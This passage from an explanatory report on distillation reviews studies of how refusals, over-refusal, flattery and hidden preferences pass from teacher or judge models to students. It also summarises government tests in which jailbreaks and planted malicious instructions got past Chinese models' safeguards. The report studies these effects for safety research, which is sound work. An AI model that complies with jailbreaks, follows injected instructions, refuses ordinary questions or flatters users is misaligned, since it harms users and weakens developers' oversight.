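Budathoki and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to the student's layout rather than the teacher's, but the combination also seems to matter in their results. Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate was 18% when only the student used the markers, 17% when only the teacher did, and 51% when both did. Llama's HarmBench rate rose sharply when student and teacher used the same layout, with or without markers, and barely changed when they used different ones. A lab using the same teacher could therefore keep or lose many of its model's refusals depending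 on the layout it chooses.

### Inheriting a weakened refusal

A teacher that refuses too little can also weaken its student's refusals, even through harmless text. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this weakness passes on in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*. They found a direction in each model's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and subtracted it at increasing strength to make the model refuse less. The weakened models, one Llama 2 and one Qwen2.5, answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts. The researchers then trained copies of the original models on those answers, and a control copy of each on the unweakened model's answers to the same prompts.

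The researchers tested everything on 100 harmful prompts and calculated a transfer ratio:

$$\tau=\frac{S_{\text{weakened}}-S_{\text{control}}}{T_{\text{weakened}}-T_{\text{normal}}}$$

$T$ is the percentage of harmful prompts that the teacher answered unsafely, and $S$ is the same figure for a student. A ratio of 0 means the student inherited none of the teacher's weakness, and 1 means it inherited all of it. For example, the most weakened Qwen teacher went from 4% to 92%, a rise of 88 points. Its student reached 60%, 54 points above the control student's 6%, so the ratio is 54/88, or 0.61.

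| Strength of weakening | None (control) | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 teacher | 1% | 14% | 45% | 94% | 97% |
| Llama 2 student | 2% | 1% | 5% | 25% | 33% |
| Llama 2 transfer ratio | – | −0.08 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 teacher | 4% | 23% | 59% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 6% | 12% | 25% | 41% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 transfer ratio | – | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

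Llama's refusals held up until its teacher was complying with nearly everything, while Qwen's declined steadily. The control students hardly changed, so training these models on their own normal answers did little harm, possibly because the text was close to what they would have written.

The main gap in the experiment is that König and colleagues didn't weaken a teacher in a random direction. Disturbing a model in any way might produce text that erodes a student's refusals, in which case the student wouldn't be inheriting the teacher's weakness. The students were also copies of their teachers, so the ratios may not apply to a rival's model. They are more relevant to a company that trains a popular open model on text from a version of that model that someone has stripped of its refusals.

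### Refusals that depend on a trigger

In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues tested whether a teacher can pass on an extra refusal. They trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger, such as the word "BadMagic" or the number 86465, and to behave normally otherwise. The teachers refused 99.6% of the triggered requests. For comparison, the researchers trained other teachers on exam questions to give them a broader property. Students from the same model family then learned from 3,000 of a teacher's number lists or 3,000 of its answers to ordinary questions.

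Some of the exam knowledge passed to the student even through lists of numbers. A small Qwen student's score on ARC-Challenge, a school science test, rose from 50.0% to 56.3% after it trained on number lists from an exam-trained teacher, and fell to 47.4% after it trained on lists from an ordinary teacher. The evidence from GPQA, a harder science test, is weaker, because the same student gained 3.5 points from the exam-trained teacher's lists and 2.0 from the ordinary teacher's. Most of the results also come from a single training run.

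The triggered refusals didn't pass through text. Students trained on a teacher's text refused 1.7% of triggered requests, compared with 2.2% for models without this training. But students trained to match the teacher's probabilities refused 20.5% on average. The rate reached 85.5% in one Gemma student whose trigger was a combination of common words such as "name" and "many".

Mansurov and colleagues explain this by how much of the teacher's behavior the student is exposed to. Training on exam questions changes a teacher's output slightly in many places, whereas a trigger changes it drastically in one situation, which never appears in the sampled text. If the training also slightly raised the teacher's chance of opening any reply with an apology, to one in 10,000, then 3,000 replies would probably contain no such apology, and a student trained only on the text would learn nothing about it.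 The teacher's probabilities would show the slight increase at the start of every reply, so a student trained on them could learn it.

An ordinary refusal also depends on a kind of trigger, a harmful request. The result therefore supports the developers' claim about a lab that buys only text and asks only harmless questions. The comparison isn't exact, because "BadMagic" is an arbitrary word, while a model's refusals may be part of a general caution that also affects its ordinary answers. König's students inherited a change in refusals from harmless text, probably because the researchers had altered the teacher's activations on harmless prompts too.

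### Refusing too much

Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared ordinary chat models with models trained to reason, including four of the distilled Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. In a machine-ethics test, the models read short descriptions of something a person had done, such as telling a scared little brother that the dentist was going to hurt, and had to answer "wrong" or "not wrong". The distilled models refused to answer 32.00% of the time, compared with 0.52% for the ordinary models.

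This doesn't show that they inherited the habit from R1. Kini and colleagues didn't test R1 itself, and models trained to reason by other methods also refused too often. Those trained by reinforcement learning refused 15.77% of the time, and those fine-tuned on worked reasoning refused 82.73% of the time. The fine-tuned models also refused 74% of factual questions about 2023 news, which looks more like a general failure to answer than moral caution.

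The distilled models were also much worse at refusing harmful requests, with a safety score of 20% on a set of such requests, compared with 80% for the ordinary models. They declined only 8% of questions about events after their training data ended, which they could not have known the answers to, while the ordinary models declined 25%. But they were better at protecting personal details. When the prompt included examples that encouraged disclosure, they leaked the details in 50% of cases, compared with 97% for the ordinary models.

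So a model can refuse too often on some kinds of question and too rarely on others, and how often it refuses on one kind is a poor guide to the rest. A lab that tested these students only on the moral questions might have worried about excessive caution and missed their readiness to help with harmful requests.

Another problem with the comparison is that DeepSeek's R1 release lists pretrained models, not chat models, as the starting points for its students of these sizes. The students may therefore never have had the refusals that Kini's group counts as lost. In that case, the low safety score would show that DeepSeek's 800,000 training samples didn't teach them to refuse harmful requests reliably, not that the training weakened an existing tendency to refuse.

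### Passing on refusal deliberately

A developer can design the training so that a student learns to refuse. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) used a teacher that refused everything to train students that still answered ordinary questions.

The researchers made the teacher by adding a refusal direction to a chat model's activations at every token. The teacher refused harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so a student that simply copied it would have been useless. They had the teacher respond to 160 harmless instructions and compared its probabilities with the original model's at each token. They then picked the 50 tokens whose probability the refusal direction raised most consistently. Some were opening words such as "Sorry", and others, such as "illegal" and "unethical", came from the explanation that followed.

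The student, another copy of the original model, then wrote its own responses to 100 harmful prompts. At each position, training moved its probabilities for those 50 tokens towards the teacher's, without directly targeting the rest of its vocabulary. Training included no refusals of harmless requests.

Across seven sets of harmful prompts, the average rate of unsafe answers fell from 4.6% to 1.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 2.9% to 0.9% for Qwen3-4B. The two Llama models improved less, from 5.3% to 4.1% and from 3.8% to 3.5%. Average scores on general ability changed by less than one point for all four models.

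A poor choice of tokens can make the student much less safe. When Li and colleagues chose the tokens for Llama 3 8B using the original model's responses instead of the refusing teacher's, most of the chosen tokens were line breaks. The student learned to insert blank paragraphs instead of refusing, and its rate of unsafe answers on one test rose from 1% to 75%.

The evidence that SafeSteer avoids over-refusal is good but indirect. The students' win rate on ordinary instructions fell by at most two points, and on 300 such instructions their internal activations were nearly the same as the original model's. A student that had begun to refuse ordinary questions would have done much worse. The researchers didn't report a test on the requests where over-refusal is most likely, which are harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer.

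In SafeSteer, too, a model learns from an altered copy of itself. A company couldn't easily do this with a rival's closed model, because the method needs access to the teacher's activations and probabilities. The method also requires a model that can already refuse, so it wouldn't work on one that has only been pretrained.

### Chinese and American models compared

In a joint advisory in September 2026, three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested models from several of these labs. If distillation strips out safeguards, those models should do badly.

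CAISI's parent agency, NIST, reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting around refusals, compared with 8% for American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. iHLS's *Study Flags Security Gaps and CCP Alignment in Chinese DeepSeek AI Models* lists OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss among the American models tested, so the evaluation didn't only compare open models with closed ones.

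Later results are more mixed. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI reports that the model refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of ten practical tasks that involved building an attack on known software flaws. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 also did poorly. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American testers found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to build exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. The assessment also compares K3's hacking skill with that of closed American models, but this comparison can't show which models are better protected because, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network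 attack* points out, the testers had switched off the American models' outside safeguards.

None of this can show that distillation caused the differences. In the safeguard tests on GLM-5.2, CAISI ran the American models as the public gets them, with the developers' classifiers on. It ran the Chinese open-weight models on its own servers with no added protection, as a user who downloaded them might. This is a fair way to test what a malicious user could do with each. But a Chinese model could do worse in such a test even if it refused as often as an American one, because only the American model was also protected by a classifier.

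The labs also differ in which pretrained models they start from, how much safety training of their own they do, and which governments they answer to. CAISI had no version of GLM-5.2 trained without American models' outputs for comparison. To isolate the effect of distillation, someone would have to train two copies of the same base model, one on a rival's answers and one on similar text from elsewhere, give both the same safety training, and test them without outside filters.

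The accused labs' models also vary a good deal in how well they resist misuse. TechRepublic's *Chinese AI Models Are Rising Fast. Should You Trust Them?* reports that the testing company Holistic AI found MiniMax's M2 more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT, while role-play tricks worked more than 70% of the time on some of Moonshot's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen models. All three companies are on the security agencies' list. If the accusations are true, distilling from American models doesn't by itself determine how well a model resists misuse.

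A lab can also add restrictions that its model would be unlikely to learn from American models. NIST describes an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, as highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Moonshot probably produced this pattern through its own training or choice of data. The weak safeguards against hacking in its later model may also reflect the company's training choices, regardless of what it took from Claude.

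## What ratings and scores can pass on

Ratings and scores can shape a company's model even if it never trains on a rival's text. When people or a reward model compare its answers with a rival's, the model learns whatever the raters liked about the rival's answers. Contractors working on Google's Gemini, for example, compared its answers with Claude's. When a rival's model does the judging, as Anthropic says Claude did for DeepSeek, it may also pass on its own preferences, possibly including some unrelated to the answers it judges.

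### How a comparison becomes a reward

Suppose company A shows raters pairs of answers, one from its own model and one from B's. B's answers are longer and more cautious, and the raters prefer them 60% of the time. A trains a reward model on these votes. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, write in this form:

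$$P(R_1 \succ R_2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers answer $R_1$ to answer $R_2$, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores that the reward model gives them. Equal scores mean a 50% chance. To match the votes, the reward model has to score B's answers higher by

$$r_B - r_A = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

The reward model is given the text but not which company's model wrote it, so it has to attribute the 0.41 to something in the answers. If B's answers are always both longer and more cautious, we can't tell from the votes whether the raters liked the length, the caution, or something else, such as accuracy. The reward model might attribute 0.25 to length and 0.16 to caution. A's model would then get a higher score for padding any answer, even where B's model would have answered in one word.

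How much this changes A's model depends on the training. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward, $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the model and its starting version, to keep the model from drifting too far. If two kinds of answer differ in reward by 0.41, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring kind by $e^{0.41/\beta}$, or $1.5^{1/\beta}$. Say A's model originally wrote long, cautious answers half the time. With $\beta = 1$, it would write them 60% of the time after training, as often as the raters preferred them. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds would rise about 58-fold, and it would write them 98% of the time. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an earlier finding of this kind, that reinforcement learning from human feedback "dramatically amplifies" a slight skew towards length in the data.

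A's model learns only from differences between the two models that correlate with the raters' choices, so it does not become a copy of B's. If B's cautious answers usually lose, A's model will become less cautious and less like B's.

### What raters and reward models favour

Raters often favour particular styles. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 human comparisons from a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one answer used a list, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time. Jargon had a smaller effect, with people choosing the answer that contained it 54.4% of the time.

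The researchers then had a language model rewrite answers to create pairs that differed mainly in one feature. They showed the pairs to people, four reward models trained on the dataset, and three chatbots acting as judges. The models preferred the more structured answer in 89.5% of pairs and the wordier one in 60.1%.

This doesn't prove that the models exaggerate people's liking for lists. People mostly liked the structured answers in these pairs too, and the reward models disagreed with the majority of raters only about 15% of the time. A reward model also gives each answer a fixed score, so if it has learned a mild preference for lists, it will always score a list above an otherwise identical answer, even if only 60% of people would choose the list.

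The models differed from people more clearly on other features. The reward models disagreed with most raters on more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness or jargon. The chatbots preferred a flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. If a rival's model tends to flatter, a company that uses a chatbot to compare answers could teach its own model to flatter, even though its users don't prefer flattering answers.

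The evidence on length is less consistent. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that in one set of human comparisons, the chosen answers averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a length bias in three model judges but none in a fourth, Skywork. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), researchers padded correct answers to maths questions. An older reward model scored the padded answers higher, while some of the best recent ones scored them lower. If company A trained its model with one of these recent reward models, it might push the model towards shorter answers.

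Correcting for length can cause other problems. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that reward models rely on several superficial features at once, so when a developer suppresses one, training exploits the others. It cites two methods that weakened the link between length and reward but more than doubled the failure rate on questions where people wanted a longer answer. Rubrics can also favor longer answers. In another study the paper cites, criteria that reward an answer for including something made up 90.2% of the rubric's weight, and longer answers met more of them. A company that writes its rubric by noting what a rival's answers contain could unintentionally reward length.

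Votes can also depend on things that aren't in the text. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site where people compare chatbots, notes that users may rate a reply more highly because it arrived quickly. A reward model trained on these votes is given only the text, so it may learn to give higher scores to the faster chatbot's writing style.

### When raters dislike caution

The raters in the example liked B's caution, but people often vote against refusals. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users choose between two models' answers. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time, compared with 16% for refusals for technical reasons, such as having no access to current data, and 8% for refusals on ethical grounds.

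Some of this difference may come from the kinds of request that models refuse, which Pasch didn't adjust for. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, addressed this by comparing conversations in which the same model refused one request and answered a nearly identical one. In seven of 13 sets of conversations, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect.

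Training on such votes would probably make a company's model refuse less than a cautious rival's, but the model might still pick up the rival's way of refusing. Pasch found that users were kinder to longer refusals that addressed the specific request. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 people rate different responses. Giving general information without the details needed to act on it cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

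Pasch (2025) found in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* that model judges rate ethical refusals, but not technical ones, significantly more favourably than people do. A company that replaces its human raters with a rival's model may therefore reward refusals that its own users would vote against.

### Judges that favour their relatives

A rival's model may not be a fair judge of a company's model if the company has already trained on the rival model's text. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three copies each of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, giving each copy 30,000 answers from one teacher, either GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3. They then had the three teachers judge the students against one another.

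The preference leakage score measures how biased judges are toward their own students. If GPT-4o's student wins 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o is the judge and 40% when Gemini is, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% higher than that. The score is the average of this excess and the corresponding one for Gemini's student, so it would be 20% if both judges were equally biased.

The pairing of GPT-4o and Gemini scored 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. Llama and Gemini also scored high as a pair, but GPT-4o and Llama scored close to zero with both groups of students. Perhaps GPT-4o and Llama have similar preferences, in which case neither would be likely to favor its own student much over the other's.

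The researchers also varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers. These scores are for the Mistral students, with the OpenAI and Google models as the two sides except in the second row, where students of those models wrote the answers:

| Model that wrote the training answers | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A student of the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
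| A close relative of the judge, such as GPT-4o for GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative, such as GPT-4o for GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

The second row matters for companies that don't know where their data came from. A company might train on answers from an open model distilled from GPT-4o. If it then used GPT-4o as a judge, its scores could be inflated even though it had never trained on GPT-4o's text.

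Much of the bias seems to come from the style of the answers. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the students' answers to remove their style before judging, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting had almost as large an effect. When asked which answers came from their own students, the judges did no better than guessing. But a small classifier trained to tell the three students apart could do so 82.4% of the time.

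Judges also favour models from their own family that haven't trained on their text. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi models judge answers from all four families, with no model judging its own. The Qwen judge supported Qwen's answers 7.6 percentage points more than the other three judges did. It supported them 16 points more than it supported the other families' answers, but that gap partly reflects quality, because Qwen's answers were the best and the other judges favoured them too. Averaged across the four families, judges supported their own family's answers 6.7 points more than the other judges did, and this hardly changed when the researchers took human ratings of the answers into account.

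Familiarity explains much of this. On average, the judges gave each token in their own family's text about twice the probability they gave to tokens from other families. Accounting for this predictability reduced the family effect by 61%.

If judges favor text that is predictable to them, reinforcement learning with a rival's judge should reward a company's model for writing more like the rival's. Awuni and colleagues didn't test this, because they didn't train any models on the verdicts. The verdicts were also very noisy. Swapping the order of two answers changed which one the judge picked 55.4% of the time, so a company that collected only one verdict per pair would mostly be learning which answer came first.

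### Preferences hidden in labels

A judge's preference for lists or familiar phrasing concerns features of the answers it rates. Researchers have also tested whether a judge can pass on a preference with no visible connection to those answers.

*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) changed Cloud and colleagues' owl experiment so that the model with the animal preference judged the number lists instead of writing them. The student, Qwen2.5-7B with no special prompt, wrote five number lists for each request. The judge was a copy of the same model with a system prompt telling it that it loved cats. The researchers calculated how much more probable each list was with the cat prompt than without it. They labelled the list with the largest increase as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected.

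They trained the student on these choices using either ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred lists or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred list more probable relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model. As a check, they trained other students with the labels reversed. On the researchers' scale, the two sets of students' preferences for cats differed by 1.22 points after fine-tuning and 13.34 after DPO. For lions, the differences were 2.26 and 13.24. Both methods had little effect on preferences for pandas, with differences of 1.35 and 1.36.

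DPO probably did better because it uses the contrast between two lists, while fine-tuning on the preferred list ignores the rejected one. But the DPO students also had up to 30,000 examples, compared with 10,000 for the others, which may explain some of the difference.

These are large effects for such a small signal. Compared with a control student, DPO on the judge's labels raised the preference for cats by 5.47 points, nearly as much as training on numbers from a teacher that preferred cats (6.52). For lions, DPO had a much larger effect than training on the teacher's numbers (9.51 points against 1.40). The signal is slightly larger than the one bit per label that Magistrali and colleagues report, because the judge's scores also determined which two of the five lists to use. There are 20 ways to choose a winner and a loser from five, which is a little over four bits, still far less than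 a teacher's text can carry.

The more important limitation is that the researchers inferred which list the judge preferred from its probabilities, not from a stated choice. They compared these probabilities with a neutral judge's to isolate the effect of the cat prompt. A company using a rival's closed model as a judge would get only a written verdict.

Magistrali and colleagues tried this too, asking the judge which of two lists better reflected its "inner preferences". If the verdicts passed on the trait, students trained on them should have shown a stronger preference for the judge's animal than students trained on the reversed verdicts. When the judge's preference came only from a system prompt, this happened on 0% of test questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas, so the effect was mostly in the opposite direction. When the judge had been trained to have the preference, the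 figures were 84% for lions and 62% for pandas, but only 2% for cats. The researchers describe these results as preliminary.

The judge and student were also copies of the same model. Hu and colleagues report that a preference can pass between model families if the comparisons contain ordinary language. They used a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues that starts with existing pairs of better and worse answers. A small OLMo model read each pair with and without a special prompt, and they kept the pairs where the prompt most increased the model's preference for the answer already marked as better. Four unrelated models, including Llama and Qwen models, showed more of the trait after DPO on the selected pairs than on random pairs.

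Aden-Ali's method only selects which comparisons the student learns from, without changing any answers or labels. If a company lets a rival's model filter its preference data, its own model could, in principle, pick up traits in the same way. But Aden-Ali's method selects pairs for one trait as strongly as it can, while an ordinary filter would select mostly for quality.

### One score per answer

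In reinforcement learning, the student usually keeps writing new answers for the judge to score, instead of learning from fixed pairs. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested whether a hidden preference can pass this way, without comparing the judge's scores with a neutral judge's.

They used GRPO, a common training method. The student writes several answers to the same prompt, here eight, and training makes each answer more or less likely depending on how its score compares with the others'. The students were small Llama and Qwen models that wrote only numbers or invented words. The judge was a copy of the student that had been given a favourite animal, and its score was the log-probability it assigned to the student's text.

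Any judge of this kind will change the student somehow, for example by rewarding typical-looking lists. Kim and Choi therefore trained students in pairs from the same starting weights and compared them. One student might have a judge that preferred sloths, and the other a judge that preferred lemurs. They tried 48 combinations of student, text, animals and method of giving the judge its preference, but dropped two because the student wrote too few valid lists. The preference clearly passed to the student in 17 of the remaining 46, including some in which the student wrote only numbers. In the other 29, they couldn't establish that it had passed.

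The effect was small even where the researchers found it. For a typical shift, the ratio of the two animal names' probabilities differed by about 7% between the paired students. If one student gave the two names equal probability, the other would split them roughly 52 to 48. When the researchers sampled answers for 12 of the combinations, the choice of animal changed in only two, and chance could explain that.

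A further test confirmed that the preference came from the scores. The researchers gave both students in a pair the average of the two judges' scores, which kept everything the judges agreed on. The students still changed as much as before, but the difference in their preferences disappeared in both combinations tested. Replacing the scores with ranks from worst to best had no detectable effect, so a company can't remove such a preference just by rescaling a judge's scores.

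For a single training step, Kim and Choi approximate the change in the student's preference, $\Delta B$, as

$$\Delta B \approx \eta \sum_i A_i k_i$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $A_i$ is how far answer $i$ scored above or below the others, and $k_i$ is how much the preference strengthens when that answer is made more likely. Suppose the answers are two lists, with $k$ equal to 0.02 for the first and −0.02 for the second. A judge that gives them advantages of 1 and −1 raises the preference by $0.04\eta$. A judge that reverses those advantages lowers it by the same amount. If a judge's preference for sloths affects its scores in a way unrelated to $k$, the increases and decreases cancel out over many lists, and the student does not pick up the preference.

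This seems to be what happens when the judge is a different model. Kim and Choi had the Qwen model judge Llama's lists and the Llama model judge Qwen's. The judge's favourite animal still affected its scores, but it raised the scores of different lists, and the correlation with the pattern from the student's own model was at most 0.12. They detected no transfer in any combination, nor in 16 tests with larger judges of 8 billion parameters, some from the student's own family.

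They repeated the experiment with judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers, again using copies of the student. The judge's disposition had an established effect by the end of training in six of 12 combinations, but in two of those the student moved away from the judge's preference. The largest shift in the students' choices was about one percentage point. This result is less alarming than the animal experiments with text might suggest, though 80 training steps is a short run by commercial standards.

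### A score for every token

Scores can carry more when the teacher gives one for each token. Tang and Yen used on-policy distillation to test whether their harm-accepting and harm-avoiding Qwen3-32B teachers could influence students that never saw the teachers' text. Qwen2.5-7B and Granite answered the main experiment's questions themselves, and one of the teachers supplied the scores. The table shows how often the students then avoided harm on ManagerBench, averaged over three training runs:

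| Teacher that supplied the scores | Qwen2.5-7B | Granite-4.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 34.9% | 24.1% |
| Harm-accepting | 28.4% | 33.4% |
| Unmodified | 35.5% | 39.5% |
| Harm-avoiding | 35.8% | 42.5% |

The two opposed teachers left their students 7.4 points apart for Qwen2.5-7B and 9.1 for Granite. These gaps are less than half the size of those in the experiments where students trained on the teachers' text, which averaged about 23 and 20 points respectively. But the direction was the same in all three runs for both students, and every difference was statistically significant. Granite and the teachers come from different developers, so in its case the disposition passed between developers through scores alone.

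Scores from the harm-avoiding teacher left Qwen2.5-7B about as careful as scores from the unmodified one did, so nearly all of its gap came from the harm-accepting teacher. Granite became more careful with every teacher, but its accuracy on new questions fell in all nine runs. A company that saw this drop would know something had gone wrong with the training, but it might not look for a change in values.

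*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) reports that misalignment, too, passed to students when the teacher only scored their tokens.

Token-by-token scores carry more information partly because there are so many of them. Each of Tang and Yen's students generated 13,888 answers during training. Qwen2.5-7B's answers averaged 444 tokens at first and more than 600 by the end, so the teacher supplied over six million scores. Kim and Choi's students received about 20,000 scores, one for each list.

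Scores for each token also show where the student should change. Suppose an answer has 500 tokens and the two opposed teachers would choose differently at ten of them. A teacher that scores every token can mark down those ten and leave the rest alone. If a judge instead gives the whole answer seven out of ten, training makes all 500 tokens more or less likely, and the student can learn which ones mattered only by comparing many answers. Most of the grade will also reflect things other than the trait. In Kim and Choi's experiment, the judge's favourite animal accounted for only 0.4% to 4% of the judge's effect on the scores.

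An early mistake by Tang and Yen shows that how scores are assigned to tokens can matter a lot. They first used a version of the method that counted the scores of later tokens against earlier ones. Because most tokens added a small penalty, the student could score better by stopping early, and its average answer shrank from 449 tokens to six within 125 steps. They discarded that run.

The two studies differ in more than the number of scores. Tang and Yen's students were several times larger than the other study's and wrote ordinary English, and adversarial training gave their teachers the disposition. Neither study tested a rival's judge that gives each ordinary answer a single grade, which is what a company would usually get from a closed model.

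Li and colleagues came closer to this in another part of their preference leakage study. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on text written by people, had it write two answers to each of many ordinary requests, and asked either GPT-4o or Gemini to pick the better one. After DPO on these verdicts, the preference leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for students trained on the judges' own answers. Training on the verdicts had apparently moved each student slightly towards its judge's preferences, even though the two models came from different developers and the student saw none of the judge's text. The study didn't test whether the students' values had changed too.

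## What released models show of a rival's style and identity

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the teacher and could check what it passed on. Anyone studying a released model has to infer both from what the model writes. Style is the easiest trait to recognise, and an early study of ChatGPT imitations found that they had mostly picked up its style.

### Style and accuracy

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly public ChatGPT conversations and answers. In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, about 70 crowd workers rated roughly 70% of the fine-tuned models' replies as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of general knowledge, factual questions and coding, the models did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes worse.

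When asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another, ChatGPT and the best student model both wrote an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, while the student's was wrong throughout but sounded just as sure. A rater who didn't know the subject could easily have missed the errors.

The students did learn facts when the training text covered the relevant subject. After training on 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers resembling one factual test, a student came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that test. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that copying a narrow skill was feasible, but that improving the base model would help more than further imitating ChatGPT broadly.

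The pessimistic half of this finding no longer holds for mathematics when the student learns from reasoning traces. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on just 1,000 worked solutions from OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. Its score on a set of competition problems rose from 39.8% to 53.4%. Training on answers to the same questions from Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write a reasoning trace, raised it only to 42.6%. These figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because the researchers kept only the 19 of 24 student models that improved. The students were also both trained and tested on mathematics, so this is a much stronger version of the narrow success from 2023. It isn't evidence that a few thousand answers can now pass on a teacher's general knowledge.

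### Classifiers and family trees

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how distinctive each model's style is. They collected 11,000 replies each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and trained a classifier on 10,000 replies from each model to identify the source. The classifier was right on 97.1% of the remaining replies, compared with 20% for guessing.

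Much of this comes from word choice. For example, ChatGPT often used "certainly", and Claude often used "according to the text". A classifier trained on replies with the punctuation removed and the words shuffled still identified the source model 88.9% of the time. When another model paraphrased the original replies, accuracy fell only to 91.4%.

A model trained on another model's replies picks up these habits. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen base model on Llama's replies and another on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. When they fine-tuned a Llama and a Gemma base model on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%.

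A classifier can measure how closely two models' replies resemble each other, but it can't show which model learned from the other. Sun and colleagues left one model out of a classifier's training, then had the classifier assign that model's replies to the remaining models. It assigned 82.8% of Grok's replies to ChatGPT, which fits Elon Musk's partial admission that xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology. But it also assigned 55.9% of ChatGPT's replies to Phi-4, a small Microsoft model trained on a lot of synthetic text. ChatGPT is very unlikely to have been trained on Phi-4's outputs, and the reverse is much more plausible.

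A classifier trained to tell models apart has to choose one of the models it knows, even when the right answer is none of them. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) gave real photographs to a classifier trained on four image generators, and the classifier put 89% of its probability on one of them, FLUX.2. A second classifier, which used different image features, slightly favoured another generator, HiDream.

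Family trees built from shared word habits have the same problems. To make one, a researcher counts how often each model uses each word, joins the two models with the most similar counts, treats them as a single branch, and repeats until every model is on the tree. This produces a tree for any set of models, related or not. It also gives each model one line of descent, although a model may have learned from several others. To find out how often such trees are wrong, someone would have to test the method on models whose ancestry is known.

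The newest general-purpose models can name a text's source without special training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Frontier models need only one text*, using stories, news articles and op-eds by 34 models from 11 labs. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each named the right lab for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For the other eight labs, accuracy was at most 35%. They usually mistook texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude's and texts by Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT's.

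Desai and colleagues suggest that distillation may be the reason. Another possibility is that the models were trained on little of Kimi's writing and name a better-known model instead. The same study found that models identify human authors much better when their training data probably included a lot of those authors' work. But unfamiliarity alone wouldn't explain why Kimi is mistaken for Claude and Qwen for GPT, so each probably resembles the particular model it is mistaken for.

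### Comparing a model with its predecessor

Some of the resemblance between two models may be older than any distillation. Rawat and colleagues therefore look at how a model has changed since an earlier version. They have each candidate teacher answer the same questions, then measure how well the suspected student and its predecessor predict each answer $y$. The score is

$$s(y) = \ell_R(y) - \ell_S(y)$$

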